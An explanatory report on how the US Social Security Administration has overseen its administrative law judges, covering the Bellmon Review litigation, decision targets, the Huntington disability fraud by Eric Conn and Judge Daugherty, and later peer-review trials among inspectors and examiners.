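SSA can easily identify judges who allow 90 percent of their claims, but the law limits what it can do about them. If the warehouse worker's judge believes that pain keeps her from light work, SSA may not press the judge to find otherwise, or to allow fewer claims like hers. This protection, decisional independence, covers how a judge finds facts and weighs evidence, but the judge must still follow SSA's rules. In the early 1980s, SSA tested the limits of this protection with the Bellmon Review, a programme that singled out judges with high allowance rates.

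### What the law forbids and permits

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and related statutes protect judges mainly through their terms of employment. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, sets their pay regardless of the agency's opinion of them. They are exempt from the performance appraisals that other civil servants receive, and they cannot earn bonuses. The agency must assign them cases in rotation where possible, and nobody may discuss the facts of a pending case with a judge in private. To dismiss a judge, the agency must prove good cause at a hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body that decides federal employment disputes.

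SSA still controls law and policy. When it reviews a judge's decision, it has all the powers it would have had in making the decision itself. The table combines these statutes with court rulings from the 1980s.

| Subject | What SSA may do | What SSA may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Bind judges to its regulations, even ones they think mistaken | Tell a judge which witness to believe |
| Review | Reverse or remand through the Appeals Council, and study closed cases | Interfere in a live case by any other route |
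| Training | Teach the rules and point out badly reasoned decisions | Use training to press for fewer allowances |
| Scheduling | Set reasonable goals for output | Dictate how to decide a particular case |
| Discipline | Ask the Board to find good cause | Rate judges or pay them by results |

Simon Nash, who ran SSA's hearing office in Buffalo, New York, brought the first important case. In 1975 SSA had a backlog of 113,000 appeals, and a new director of hearings set out to clear it. Nash objected to some of the director's methods. In 1978 a regional chief judge demoted Nash to ordinary judge without giving reasons or a hearing.

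In *Nash v. Califano* (1980), Nash alleged that staff outside the appeals process told judges how long hearings should last and how much evidence to collect. He also alleged that SSA imposed monthly quotas and monitored "reversal rates", the share of state agency denials that each judge overturned. According to Nash, officials let it be known that 50 percent was acceptable and counselled judges who strayed from it. The trial judge dismissed the case because he saw no injury to Nash. The Second Circuit disagreed and let Nash sue, without deciding whether his allegations were true. In a later brief, the Justice Department said the ruling recognised a "qualified right" of decisional independence.

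### How SSA picked judges for review

In June 1980, while Nash was waiting for his trial, Congress passed the amendment that gave the Bellmon Review its name. The Appeals Council had reviewed all judges' decisions until the mid-1970s, when claims under the new SSI programme overwhelmed it. Senator Henry Bellmon wanted to restore the reviews. He complained that a claimant's chances depended on drawing an "easy" or a "hanging" judge, and that there seemed to be more easy ones. He proposed reviewing the allowances of the most generous judges. The amendment required SSA to review judges' "decisions", but did not mention allowances or high allowance rates.

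An SSA working group advised in August 1980 that the reviews should include some denials, to avoid biasing judges. SSA's lawyers also saw a legal risk in targeting generous judges. Louis Hays, the official in charge of hearings, nevertheless decided to review only allowances at first. He reasoned that claimants already appealed many denials, while nobody appealed an allowance. SSA's preliminary study had also suggested that judges with high allowance rates made the most mistaken allowances.

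The reviews began in October 1981. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), SSA selected the 106 judges, about 13 percent of the total, who allowed at least 70 percent of claims. It also selected whole hearing offices with allowance rates of at least 74 percent, but soon stopped selecting by office. SSA then reviewed 100, 75, 50 or 25 percent of each judge's allowances, depending on the judge's "own-motion rate", the share of decisions that the Appeals Council stepped in to correct.

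To get off the list, a judge needed an own-motion rate of 5 percent or less for three months in a row. An SSA office had called this standard "unrealistic, essentially arbitrary ... and possibly inequitable", and no judge ever met it. It was hard to meet even for a judge whose long-run rate was exactly 5 percent. If reviewers checked 20 of that judge's allowances a month, at most one could be corrected, and the judge would pass a given month about 74 percent of the time but three in a row only about 40 percent of the time. With a long-run rate of 10 percent, the chance of passing three in a row falls to 6 percent. The own-motion rate across all Bellmon cases in fiscal year 1982 was 18.1 percent. SSA soon replaced the 5 percent standard with one close to the rate in a national random sample, but did not tell judges in general about the change.

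In September 1982 Hays sent every judge a memorandum explaining the programme and announcing a plan for feedback. The chief judge would describe the faults in a judge's decisions, and a regional chief judge would meet the judge to discuss them. If the decisions did not improve, more counselling or training would follow, and after that SSA would consider "other steps". Judges took "other steps" to mean dismissal proceedings. Hays denied it, but participants in an internal meeting had discussed referring judges who did not change for personnel action. SSA scheduled the first counselling sessions for January 1983 but never held them.

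By then SSA was moving from allowance rates to own-motion rates as the basis for choosing judges for review. Sources date the change to April 1982, December 1982 or March 1983. In mid-1983 SSA also began reviewing unappealed denials by judges whose denials the Appeals Council often took up on appeal, and it told only the judges concerned. Hays testified that he had kept quiet because the matter was likely to come up in litigation.

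In June 1984 Hays's successor stopped selecting individual judges and relied instead on a larger random sample, to which he added denials a month later. He said that the targeted judges' decisions had improved, citing own-motion rates that had moved closer to the national rate. These rates were weaker evidence than he claimed, because SSA was by then choosing judges by their own-motion rates in the random sample. That sample at first covered 7.5 percent of allowances, or about 11 cases a year for a judge with 150 allowances. Many judges picked for high rates on 11 cases will have been unlucky, and their rates will fall when reviewers look at more cases, even if the judges change nothing.

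### Why the judges won no order

The Association of Administrative Law Judges sued in January 1983, arguing that SSA was using accuracy as a pretext for cutting allowances. Its evidence included Hays's performance plan, which listed lower allowance rates as an objective. Hays had called a decline in allowance rates "good news", and SSA referred to its budget forecasts of allowance rates as "goals". Internal reports on the judges under review tracked their allowance rates without mentioning quality. Hays replied that he wanted better and more consistent decisions, and expected lower rates to follow because generous judges made more errors.

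Testimony about the office in Fort Smith, Arkansas, supported both accounts. Its judges allowed about 90 percent of claims, far more than judges in Little Rock who heard appeals from the same state agency. Two of the Fort Smith judges suggested that the Council review all their work. SSA reviewed it, found serious weaknesses, and brought the two judges to headquarters for training. Both testified that a trainer had told them they could escape scrutiny only by lowering their rates to the national average of 45 to 55 percent. The trainer said he had merely answered a question about the average. He also testified that one of the judges had admitted not reading SSA's regulations.

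The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that SSA was genuinely worried about the quality of that judge's decisions. When headquarters rewrote some of the Fort Smith decisions as examples, it kept the original results, which fits SSA's explanation. But the court largely agreed with the judges about the programme as a whole. It called targeting by allowance rate "of dubious legality" because Congress had not asked for it and SSA had included judges without checking whether their decisions were wrong. Selecting judges by own-motion rate was closer to SSA's stated purpose, but officials had remained so preoccupied with allowance rates that judges could reasonably feel pressure to allow fewer claims. The court found no judge who had consciously given in, but it thought the pressure might have influenced close cases, especially those that depended on subjective evidence such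 as pain, as the warehouse worker's claim does.

The court nevertheless entered judgment for the government in September 1984. SSA had stopped targeting individual judges three months earlier, so the court saw no need for an order. It also said that SSA had violated the spirit of the Administrative Procedure Act, "if no specific provision thereof". The judges had helped to end the programme but did not obtain a ruling that it was illegal.

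Claimants and New York City brought the next challenge, *Stieberger v. Heckler* (1985), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. SSA defended its focus on allowances by noting that claimants already appealed more than half of all denials. The court answered that an appeal shows a judge only that the claimant is dissatisfied. A judge may well read being singled out by an employer for their results as an instruction. The judge also creates the record that every later reviewer depends on. If a judge under pressure asked the warehouse worker fewer questions about her pain, the transcript would not show the Appeals Council that anything was missing.

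The court also doubted SSA's measure of error. Under a policy called non-acquiescence, SSA did not consider itself bound in later cases by appeals court rulings it disagreed with. A judge in New York could therefore get a worse own-motion rate for following the local appeals court on how much weight to give a claimant's own doctor.

Evidence that the programme had changed results was mixed. In a survey by the political scientist Donna Cofer, 77 percent of responding judges agreed that SSA was putting tacit pressure on them to allow fewer claims, but the survey did not show whether their decisions had changed. A Senate subcommittee reported that the allowance rate had dropped from 67.2 to 51.9 percent in a year. SSA replied that the first figure covered only reviews of existing beneficiaries and excluded dismissals, while the second covered every kind of case and included dismissals. Compared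 on the same basis, the rate in disability cases had fallen from 53.0 to 51.9 percent.

The court refused to stop the random reviews, even though they still covered a larger share of allowances than of denials. It left the legality of the earlier programme for trial and ordered SSA to give ten days' notice before targeting individual judges again. In *W.C. v. Bowen* (1987), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the targeting on the narrower ground that SSA should have published the scheme for public comment before using it.

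### What the reviews achieved

GAO's *Social Security's Bellmon Reviews* (1989) followed 5,860 allowances from the random sample for fiscal year 1985. The Appeals Council left about 91 percent unchanged, reversed 231 and remanded 298. By January 1989, 434 of those 529 claimants had won benefits through new hearings, court cases or fresh applications. The reviews had kept 92 people off the rolls, or one for every 64 cases reviewed. GAO estimated the benefit savings at $6.2 million and SSA's costs at $2.4 million, not counting what the courts and government lawyers spent.

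Most claimants in the sample waited about a month longer for their money. Those whose cases the Council reversed or remanded, and who eventually won, waited between 10 and 43 months longer. The Department of Health and Human Services objected that a later award does not prove the Council wrong, since the claimant's health may have worsened or new evidence may have come in. This objection is fair for new applications and many remands, but it is less persuasive for the 136 reversals that claimants took to court, where the Council was upheld in only 12. Claimants with strong cases were probably more likely to sue, so the other reversals may have been sounder. Even so, the court record is poor for a body whose decisions SSA had used to identify which administrative law judges were making mistakes.

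Judges' allowance rates on initial claims fell from 61.8 percent in fiscal year 1981 to 54.5 percent in 1983, then rose to 61.5 percent in 1986, after the targeting had ended. GAO would not attribute these changes to the reviews, because the law, the economy and the state agencies' denial rates were changing too. A better test would compare judges whose 1981 rates were just above 70 percent with those just below. The two groups would have been almost alike, except that SSA reviewed only the first.

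The lawsuit also led SSA to drop the parts of the programme that might have helped judges improve. It abandoned the counselling plan, and in 1986 it stopped circulating individual results. Analysts were still filling in review forms in 1989, but GAO found that nobody evaluated or summarised them. Judges received feedback only if the Council reversed or remanded one of their own cases.

### What *Nash v. Bowen* settled

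Nash's case ended the same year. He had narrowed his complaint to three practices, and the Second Circuit ruled against him on all three in *Nash v. Bowen* (1989). The court held that SSA could have staff review judges' closed cases to improve later decisions, as long as the staff left pending cases to the Appeals Council. It also held that SSA could set reasonable monthly output goals.

The court had more difficulty with reversal rates. Quoting the trial judge, it said that coercing judges into denying more claims would be "a clear infringement of decisional independence". But the trial judge had found no direct pressure to keep to a fixed percentage, and an appeals court can overturn a finding of fact only if it is clearly erroneous. The court relied partly on a handwritten note in which Hays denied that the aim was to cut reversal rates. He wrote that SSA wanted better and more consistent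 decisions, and he assumed that fewer reversals would follow.

The note shows why such cases are hard to win. An official who wants better decisions and one who wants fewer allowances can run the same programme and expect the same fall in allowances. *Nash v. Bowen* therefore establishes a principle but is weak evidence that the reversal rate policy had no effect on claimants. The Second Circuit also said it was unclear whether the Administrative Procedure Act protects independence beyond its specific rules on tenure, pay and appraisal.

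### Sampling without singling out judges

In its comments to GAO, the Department said that it should choose cases for review based on features of the case, not of the judge. SSA's regulation on own-motion review has since adopted this principle. SSA may select cases at random or choose those with issues or fact patterns that make errors more likely, but under either method it may not select decisions based on which judge made them or which office issued them.

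SSA could, for example, select allowances in which a claimant over 50 won on the basis of back pain and no doctor had examined her for the agency. The warehouse worker's allowance might be among them, whoever her judge was. Selection that follows the rule can still single out a judge indirectly. If one judge writes most of the decisions that use a certain phrase, a model that flags the phrase will mostly flag that judge's decisions. SSA could check for this by comparing the share of each judge's decisions that the model selects.

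SSA can learn little about individual judges from the random sample. A sample of 5,000 allowances from 1,000 judges would include an average of five from each. To learn whether a particular judge is misapplying the rules, SSA uses the focused reviews described earlier. These are consistent with the regulation because they take place after the decisions have taken effect, so they don't delay payments. They also resemble the review of closed cases that the court approved in *Nash v. Bowen*.

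Waiting until a case is closed to review it protects the claimant in that case from interference, but protects later claimants less. A judge who knows that a focused review can lead to compulsory training, and perhaps discipline, has some reason to be careful about allowances, much like a judge under Bellmon Review. The pressure is weaker if SSA selects judges for review for several reasons, looks at denials as well as allowances, and criticises only specific legal errors. The delay also means that a focused review may find a mistaken allowance or denial that SSA then leaves in place.

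### Equal treatment and political steering

The managers' best argument starts from the principle that two claimants with the same back condition should not get opposite decisions because they drew different judges. Unless the agency checks allowances itself, nobody will. Judges have no right to ignore the regulations, and the SSA official who answers to Congress for the programme cannot correct judges without first identifying which ones need it. A high allowance rate is easy to check and a reasonable place to start looking.

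Judges reply that an allowance rate measures results, and that the people who set the "correct" rate are also responsible for the budget. An administration that wants lower spending or a shorter queue can pursue either through the same statistics without giving an order about any case, and claimants would not know. Judges also have the stronger evidence on whether the Appeals Council was a reliable standard. SSA treated the Council's view as the right answer, but the courts rejected most of its reversals that reached them.

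Both arguments are sound within limits, and the dispute depends on whether SSA has a measure of error that does not simply reflect its own preferences. Randomly sampling both allowances and denials meets most of the judges' objection, because judges cannot lower their chance of review by denying more claims. Blind re-decision would help further. Neither method would satisfy a judge who thinks SSA's rules misread the statute, but that question is for the courts to resolve.

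### Appointment and removal since 2018

Some of the judges' protections now face a constitutional challenge. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's judges are officers of the United States, so the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint them. SSA's acting head responded by approving the appointments of the agency's own judges. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Court let claimants contest earlier decisions on the ground that the judge had been improperly appointed, even if they had not raised this at their hearings.

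An essay published by the Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, describes the tension between political accountability and judicial independence. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Lucia* that clear responsibility for appointments gives the public "someone to blame for bad ones". Justice Neil Gorsuch joined that opinion, but in a patent case the same term he warned that powerful interests can capture officials who answer to politicians. One proposal would move all administrative law judges into a separate agency with its own chief judge, while each department kept the power to review their decisions. Scholars rejected the idea in the 1980s as costly and likely to make decisions less consistent, but several states use it.

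Removal matters more for the pressures the Bellmon Review created. SSA needs the Merit Systems Protection Board's agreement to dismiss a judge, and by statute the president may remove the Board's members only for cause. Critics say these two layers of protection take away the president's control over executive branch officers. A federal appeals court accepted this argument for the Securities and Exchange Commission's judges in 2022, and the Supreme Court decided that case on a different ground in 2024. Another appeals court had upheld the protection in 2021 for Labor Department judges, who, like SSA's, decide benefit claims.

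In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend the two layers of removal protection in court. That month the president also dismissed a Board member without cause, and in May the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while she contested it. If presidents can remove Board members at will, only the judges' own protection remains, and the argument against it becomes weaker.

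If judges also lost that protection, the exemption from appraisals would do little for them, because an agency could dismiss a judge whose allowance rate it disliked without a formal appraisal. Due process would still entitle the warehouse worker to an impartial judge. But she herself would have to prove that the agency had pressured the judge, and as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York observed, a claimant can hardly object to a bias that the judge never shows at the hearing.

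## Production targets and the Huntington fraud

*Nash v. Bowen* left SSA free to set reasonable goals for how many cases a judge decides. In October 2007, its chief judge asked every full-time judge to issue 500 to 700 legally sufficient decisions a year, as part of a plan to clear the hearings backlog. Dismissals counted towards the total. By 2010 a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, who was taking cash from a lawyer, was closing nearly twice the maximum and allowing almost every claim he decided.

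### How SSA set the target

SSA officials told GAO in 2021 that the agency had consulted some regional managers and found from past output that most judges already issued at least 500 decisions a year. SSA had kept no record of this work. GAO checked the data and found that 34 percent of judges had reached 500 in fiscal year 2005, 41 percent in 2006 and 43 percent in 2007. Those figures include judges who worked only part of the year, so the share among full-time judges was higher, but GAO concluded that many full-time judges had also fallen short.

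The average hearing file grew from 166 pages in 2008 to 940 in 2020. A judge who closes 500 cases in 2,080 paid hours has about 250 minutes for each. A judge who did nothing but read would have had 90 seconds a page in 2008 and 16 seconds in 2020. Dismissed cases need less reading, which frees some time for the rest. SSA says that judges have found efficient ways to review long files, but judges told GAO that a few sentences in hundreds of pages of notes can determine the result. In the warehouse worker's file, the deciding sentence might be a remark about how long she can stand.

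SSA later added supporting goals, such as scheduling an average of 50 hearings a month, and tracked each judge on electronic dashboards. From 2018 to 2020 it issued 358 formal directives to 109 judges over late cases or thin schedules. Between 2008 and 2020 it reprimanded 48 judges for productivity problems and eventually removed two of them. Most of the judges GAO spoke to were more worried about losing permission to work from home. According to an article reposted by NOSSCR, an association of claimants' representatives, the share of full-time judges who met the target rose from 38 percent in 2016 to 81 percent in 2019, then fell to 18 percent in 2020 because of the pandemic.

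After the Huntington case became public, SSA also capped each judge's output, at first at about 1,200 cases a year. It lowered the cap in steps until a judge needed permission to go over 700. Both the minimum and the cap have since lapsed in practice. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that in fiscal year 2023 hearing offices had no minimum and no limit on assignments, though SSA still expected a "sufficient" number of decisions. Judges closed an average of 301 cases that year.

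In August 2024, officials told GAO that the target of 500 to 700 was still reasonable and that they were not holding judges to it only because there were too few cases. They saw no need to reassess it. By then, an agreement with the judges' union had removed the scheduling goal as a condition for working from home. According to Chronicle Legal's figures, judges closed an average of between 356 and 425 cases each in the year to July 2026, depending on which count of active judges is right. The hearing queue is growing again, so SSA may soon have enough cases to enforce the target.

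### Why counting decisions changes them

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control policy. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Before 2007, the number of cases a judge closed roughly indicated how much work the judge had done. Once managers reward the number itself, a judge can raise it by taking less care over each case, and the decline in care does not show if nobody measures it.

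The effect on claimants depends on which decision takes less work. A judge can allow a strong claim without a hearing, and can stop at the third step if the claimant matches the list of impairments. To deny the warehouse worker, the judge has to go through all five steps, explain why her account of her pain is not fully convincing, and address the opinion of any doctor who supports her. The denial also has to be written to survive an appeal, which is not a risk with an allowance. Staff attorneys and paralegals draft most decisions, so part of the time saved is theirs, but the judge still has to instruct them and edit the draft.

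Suppose an allowance takes a judge three hours and a denial takes five. A judge who has 1,800 hours a year and allows 57 percent of claims can decide about 466. There are several ways to reach 500:

- allow 70 percent of claims instead of 57
- spend 7 percent less time on every case
- work 130 extra hours
- dismiss more cases, since a dismissal counts the same as a decision

In GAO's survey of 54 judges in six offices, 70 percent said they had worked without pay or given up annual leave in the previous year. Judges in eight of the 13 discussion groups said the pressure could harm the quality of decisions. GAO did not measure quality, and its small survey does not represent all judges.

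For state examiners, whose allowances attract more federal checks than their denials, the same pressure can favour denials.

### *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*

The judges' union and three judges sued SSA, arguing that the target was really a quota that interfered with their decisional independence by pushing them to allow more claims. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against them in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*. Posner (2015), writing for the court, assumed for the sake of argument that the target was a quota and that it raised the allowance rate. He reasoned that this would have been unlawful if SSA had wanted more allowances, but nobody claimed that it did, and the state of the disability trust fund gave it good reason to want fewer. He concluded that the Administrative Procedure Act gives judges no remedy for an incidental and unintended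 effect of their working conditions.

Posner compared the judges to workers on a poultry line who leave more bone in the chicken when the conveyor belt speeds up. The comparison is weak because no statute protects a poultry worker's judgment, and Congress protected administrative law judges partly for the sake of the people whose cases they decide. His argument about hiring was better. If SSA hired more judges, each would have more time per case and might deny more claims, yet nobody would call that interference. If every change in workload that affected results were unlawful, SSA could hardly manage its hearing offices. Posner accepted that there must be some limit, and suggested that a rule restricting hearings to 15 minutes could raise a serious due process problem.

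Judge Kenneth Ripple agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning. A test of whether a quota is "bona fide" requires courts to investigate officials' motives, which *Nash* had already shown to be difficult. He would have left such complaints to Congress, or to a claimant who could show a violation of due process.

The union lost before any trial, so no court examined whether the quota had changed decisions.

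### Do faster judges allow more claims?

Posner mentioned evidence that the judges who decide the most cases also allow a larger share of them. A 2014 review by the inspector general identified 44 judges who, in two or more years, had closed at least 700 cases and allowed at least 85 percent of them. From a sample of their decisions, it estimated that they had improperly allowed about 24,900 claims, at a cost of more than $2 billion. This is strong evidence that those judges made poor decisions, at least by the reviewers' standard, but weak evidence that speed was the cause, because the inspector general selected judges who were both fast and generous. A judge who believes that most claimants deserve benefits will probably hold fewer hearings and finish sooner, with or without a target.

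The 2023 figures do not fit the theory that generous judges are faster. The table averages the inspector general's data on the 12 judges with the highest and the 12 with the lowest allowance rates, leaving out dismissals.

| Judges | Average decisions | Average for other judges in their offices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest allowance rates | 231 | 267 |
| 12 with the lowest allowance rates | 221 | 256 |

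Both groups decided about 14 percent fewer cases than their colleagues. But SSA was not enforcing a minimum that year, so the judges had less reason to save time, and the 24 judges at the extremes may not be typical. The theory also fits the longer record poorly, since judges' average allowance rate fell after 2010 even though SSA kept the same target for most of that period.

A better test would use the 2007 change. The target gave judges who closed fewer than 500 cases a year a reason to speed up, but gave little reason to those who already closed more. If the target encouraged allowances, the allowance rate of judges below 500 should have risen relative to that of judges above it. Re-deciding a sample of both groups' cases blind would show whether errors rose too. SSA publishes no accuracy rate for judges. In 2017 GAO recommended that SSA publish measures of accuracy and consistency as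 well as timeliness, and the recommendation was still open in August 2024.

### How the Huntington scheme worked

Eric Conn, a lawyer in Floyd County, Kentucky, advertised himself on billboards as "Mr. Social Security", according to the Anchorage Daily News (2013). Many of his clients' appeals went to the Huntington hearing office, where David Daugherty was a judge.

1. Daugherty looked for Conn's cases in the office's system and assigned them to himself, taking some from other judges.
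2. Each month he telephoned Conn's office with the names of 30 to 50 clients, and for each one the word "mental" or "physical". Slone (2013), in *Testimony of Jamie Slone*, described taking these calls as an employee of the firm.
3. Conn obtained a medical report of the kind requested. He used a small group of cooperative doctors, some of whom signed forms that his staff had already filled in.
4. Daugherty allowed the claim, often without a hearing.
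5. SSA paid Conn his fee out of the client's back payments, and Conn paid Daugherty.

A U.S. Senate committee investigated for two years and held a hearing in October 2013. *Senate Hearing 113-503* contains the testimony and the staff report on Conn's firm. Investigators found that Conn had paid five doctors almost $2 million and had become the country's third-highest-paid disability lawyer, with $3.9 million in fees in 2010. They also found $96,000 in unexplained cash deposits in accounts belonging to Daugherty and his daughter.

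That was less than a sixth of what Daugherty had taken. When he pleaded guilty in 2017, he admitted receiving more than $609,000 from Conn between late 2004 and April 2011 for deciding about 3,149 cases. That comes to about 40 cases a month, in the middle of the range Slone had given. Prosecutors put the lifetime value of the benefits at more than $550 million.

SSA's 500-to-700 target made the fraud easier to overlook, because a judge who closed so many cases helped his office meet its goals. The target did not cause the fraud, since the payments began about three years before SSA set it.

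### Warnings that SSA could have acted on

Much of the scheme was visible in SSA's own records.

| Type of record | What it showed | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Daugherty issued 1,284 decisions in fiscal year 2010 | Long hours |
| Results | He denied four of those claims | A generous reading of the rules |
| Hearings | He allowed many claims on the papers alone | SSA wanted strong claims decided quickly |
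| Assignment | He moved Conn's cases to himself | Helping busy colleagues |
| Evidence | The same few doctors supported client after client, often listing the same limits | An area with few doctors |

At the national average denial rate for 2010, a judge with 1,284 decisions would have denied more than 400 claims. Each innocent explanation is possible, but it is hard to believe all five at once. Assignment records are the most useful evidence because SSA's rotation rule predicts what they should look like. If a lawyer has 400 cases in an office with eight judges, each judge should get about 50, and chance would rarely give anyone more than 70. An auditor who found 150 with one judge could tell without opening a file that something other than rotation was affecting assignments. Decisional independence would not be a defence, because it does not cover how a judge obtains cases.

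Sarah Carver, a case technician, and Jennifer Griffith, who worked on the office's docket, complained for years that Conn received special treatment, but managers did not stop it. Carver told the Senate committee that the arrangement was "a mass collusion between a judge and an attorney". Charlie Andrus, the office's chief judge, later worked with Conn to have Carver followed on days when she worked from home, hoping to catch her breaking the rules. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring to retaliate against her.

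The Senate also heard from Frank Cristaudo, who as national chief judge had issued the 2007 directive calling for more decisions. He had also supervised the region that included the Huntington office, which produced a suspicious number of decisions.

The scheme was exposed from outside SSA in May 2011, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported Daugherty's figures for 2010 and the following six months. In those six months he had allowed all 729 claims. SSA put him on leave, and he retired that summer. Conn pleaded guilty in 2017, fled the country before his sentencing, and was captured in Honduras. He received 27 years in prison in total, a psychologist who had signed reports for him received 25, and Daugherty received four.

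### Why an ordinary quality review would have missed it

If reviewers had drawn 50 of Conn's cases at random, they would have found in each file a medical report describing limits that ruled out work, and a decision that relied on it. Because reviewers ask whether the evidence in the file supports the decision, they would have found no errors, and could have said with 95 percent confidence that the error rate was below about 6 percent. With a sample of 500, that figure would have fallen to about 0.6 percent. The method assumes that the evidence is honest, and a larger sample does not test that assumption.

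To detect collusion, investigators have to compare files with each other or with information from outside them. They can search for identical forms in different claimants' files, count how often the same judge, lawyer and doctor appear together, and ask claimants how long the doctor examined them. A single repeated form may mean only that a doctor is lazy, so this kind of evidence justifies an investigation but does not prove fraud.

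### What happened to Conn's clients

By law, SSA must redecide a claim if it has reason to believe that fraud played a part in the application, and must disregard the tainted evidence. SSA delayed these new decisions at its inspector general's request while the criminal investigation continued. In May 2015 it told 1,787 former clients of Conn that it would re-examine their benefits. It suspended payments to about 900 of them but soon reversed the suspensions after protests. It did not accuse the clients of fraud.

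When SSA redecided the claims of Conn's clients, it excluded every report from four of his doctors. Claimants had to prove that they had been disabled when Daugherty decided their cases, four to eight years earlier. A client like the warehouse worker might have been truly unable to work, but Conn had little reason to collect her hospital records when the judge reliably approved his cases, and by 2015 some of them might have been gone. About half of the people whose claims SSA redecided lost their benefits.

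Many of Conn's former clients sued. In *Hicks v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky ruled that SSA had violated their right to due process. Claimants could submit other evidence, but SSA did not let them argue that the report in their own file was genuine. The court applied the *Mathews* test and found that this created a serious risk of error, and that giving claimants a chance to respond would burden SSA comparatively little. Conn's guilt did not prove that every report was false, since a doctor can examine a patient properly and still be part of a corrupt arrangement. Two other federal appeals courts also ruled for former clients, in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 SSA issued rulings that require its staff to consider a claimant's objections before disregarding evidence as fraudulent.

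### Controls since 2011

Besides the caps on output, SSA introduced focused reviews of individual judges and expanded its checks on unappealed allowances. For a time it also hid judges' names from claimants and lawyers until the day of the hearing, though this would not have stopped a judge from calling a claimant's lawyer. In 2015 Congress barred SSA from considering evidence from certain doctors, including those convicted of benefit fraud, and increased the penalties for conspiracy.

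The most relevant change is a monitoring system, described by GAO, that tracks several measures for each judge and raises an alert when any measure passes a set threshold. Hearing managers can also choose from more than 100 reports on topics such as allowance rates, late cases and processing times. In a 2025 review of judges with extreme allowance rates, the inspector general examined how often each judge's hearings involved the same representative, the kind of comparison that would have exposed Conn. The review did not assess whether SSA's own monitoring tools work.

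Limits on total output would not be enough to prevent this kind of fraud. Daugherty took money for an average of about 480 cases a year, so he could have decided only those cases and still not reached the 500 a year that SSA asked of its judges.

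## Peer review, feedback and the 2021 recommendation on quality assurance

Agencies usually respond to an honest mistake by telling the adjudicator about it. This feedback may make adjudicators more accurate, or only more consistent with one another. Suppose one examiner finds that a warehouse worker can do light work, another finds that she can do only sedentary work, and they discuss the case until both choose light work. Their decisions are now more accurate only if she can do light work.

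### Peer review among food inspectors

The strongest evidence that feedback changes decisions comes from restaurant inspections. The health department for Seattle and King County, in Washington State, oversees about 11,000 food businesses. It was planning to display ratings at restaurants, which made differences between its inspectors matter more. Elias (2017), in *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar*, gives several reasons for wanting consistency, including fairness between restaurants and between staff. Elias managed the county's food programme and ran a trial there with Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who also studied the reviews of veterans' decisions.

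Half of the inspectors, chosen at random, did 16 weeks of peer review. One day a week, each went out with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, scored the violations separately, and compared their scores. In weekly meetings the group discussed the parts of the health code that caused the most disagreement, and the department wrote guidance on them. The other half worked as before.

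*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho 2017) reports that pairs of inspectors who saw the same kitchen disagreed 60 percent of the time. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors saw staff make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and could not agree whether it was a violation. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in the peer review and comparison groups carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations that participating inspectors recorded by 17 to 19 percent. The increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed.

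The increase can't be explained by a colleague watching, because inspectors made the later visits alone. But the 28,000 inspections provide less information than 28,000 independent observations would, because Ho randomised inspectors rather than inspections. The trial also can't separate the effects of the joint visits, the weekly meetings and the new guidance.

It is less clear whether the inspectors became more accurate, because Ho measured how many violations they cited, not how many of the citations were correct. In a kitchen, more citations probably do mean fewer missed hazards, since a dirty meat slicer is a hazard whether or not an inspector looks inside it. But the raw-egg dispute was about what the code meant, and peer review could only lead inspectors to interpret it the same way. An independent team could have checked the citations by visiting the same kitchens.

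The county later used such a team to evaluate the restaurant ratings it launched in January 2017. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias 2019) reports that inspectors began citing fewer critical violations, the kind most closely linked to illness. Yet over the first 18 months the ratings had no appreciable effect on the hazards that independent contractors observed. Inspectors had apparently become more reluctant to write up a violation once it affected a restaurant's public rating. By then the county had extended peer review to all its inspectors, monthly or every two months, but substantial differences between them remained.

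### Would it work for benefit claims?

Disability examiners could easily copy the exercise, since two people can read the same electronic file from their desks. The results would be harder to interpret, because greater strictness in food inspection uncovers more of the hazards that exist, but in disability decisions it prevents some wrong allowances and causes more wrong denials. If peer review among examiners raised denials by 17 percent, we could not tell whether decisions had improved without checking whether the denials were correct.

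Pairing examiners one day in five would also cut their output by a tenth, because two people would be doing one person's job. If every state examiner did this for 16 weeks, the agencies would complete about 73,000 fewer initial claims at the 2025 rate, equal to 8 percent of the claims pending in September 2026. A trial in one or two states would reduce output far less, and SSA could measure the effect of pairing by having reviewers decide random samples of both groups' cases blind.

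Judges present a further difficulty because the law restricts private discussion of their pending cases. Federal trial judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn nevertheless tried something similar in the 1960s, meeting weekly to confer about sentences. According to Ho, Judge Theodore Levin reported that the Detroit meetings had affected about a third of sentencing decisions. That figure shows that judges listened to one another, but not that the revised sentences were better. Administrative law judges could hold such meetings about closed cases, although the claimants in those cases would gain nothing.

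A second trial, reported in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020), tested the use of outside expertise at the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office employs more than 8,000 examiners, who have an average of 19 hours for each application and must grant the patent unless they find a proper ground to refuse it. Over three years, the research team recruited 336 prominent scientists to comment on randomly selected applications, edited the comments to fit the office's rules, and submitted them.

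Examiners who received comments searched more, cited more scientific literature and granted fewer applications at the first decision. The effects were much weaker than advocates of patent peer review had predicted, and the costs were much higher, largely because scientists' comments needed extensive editing. A first refusal is also not final, because an applicant can reply with arguments or amendments through any number of rounds.

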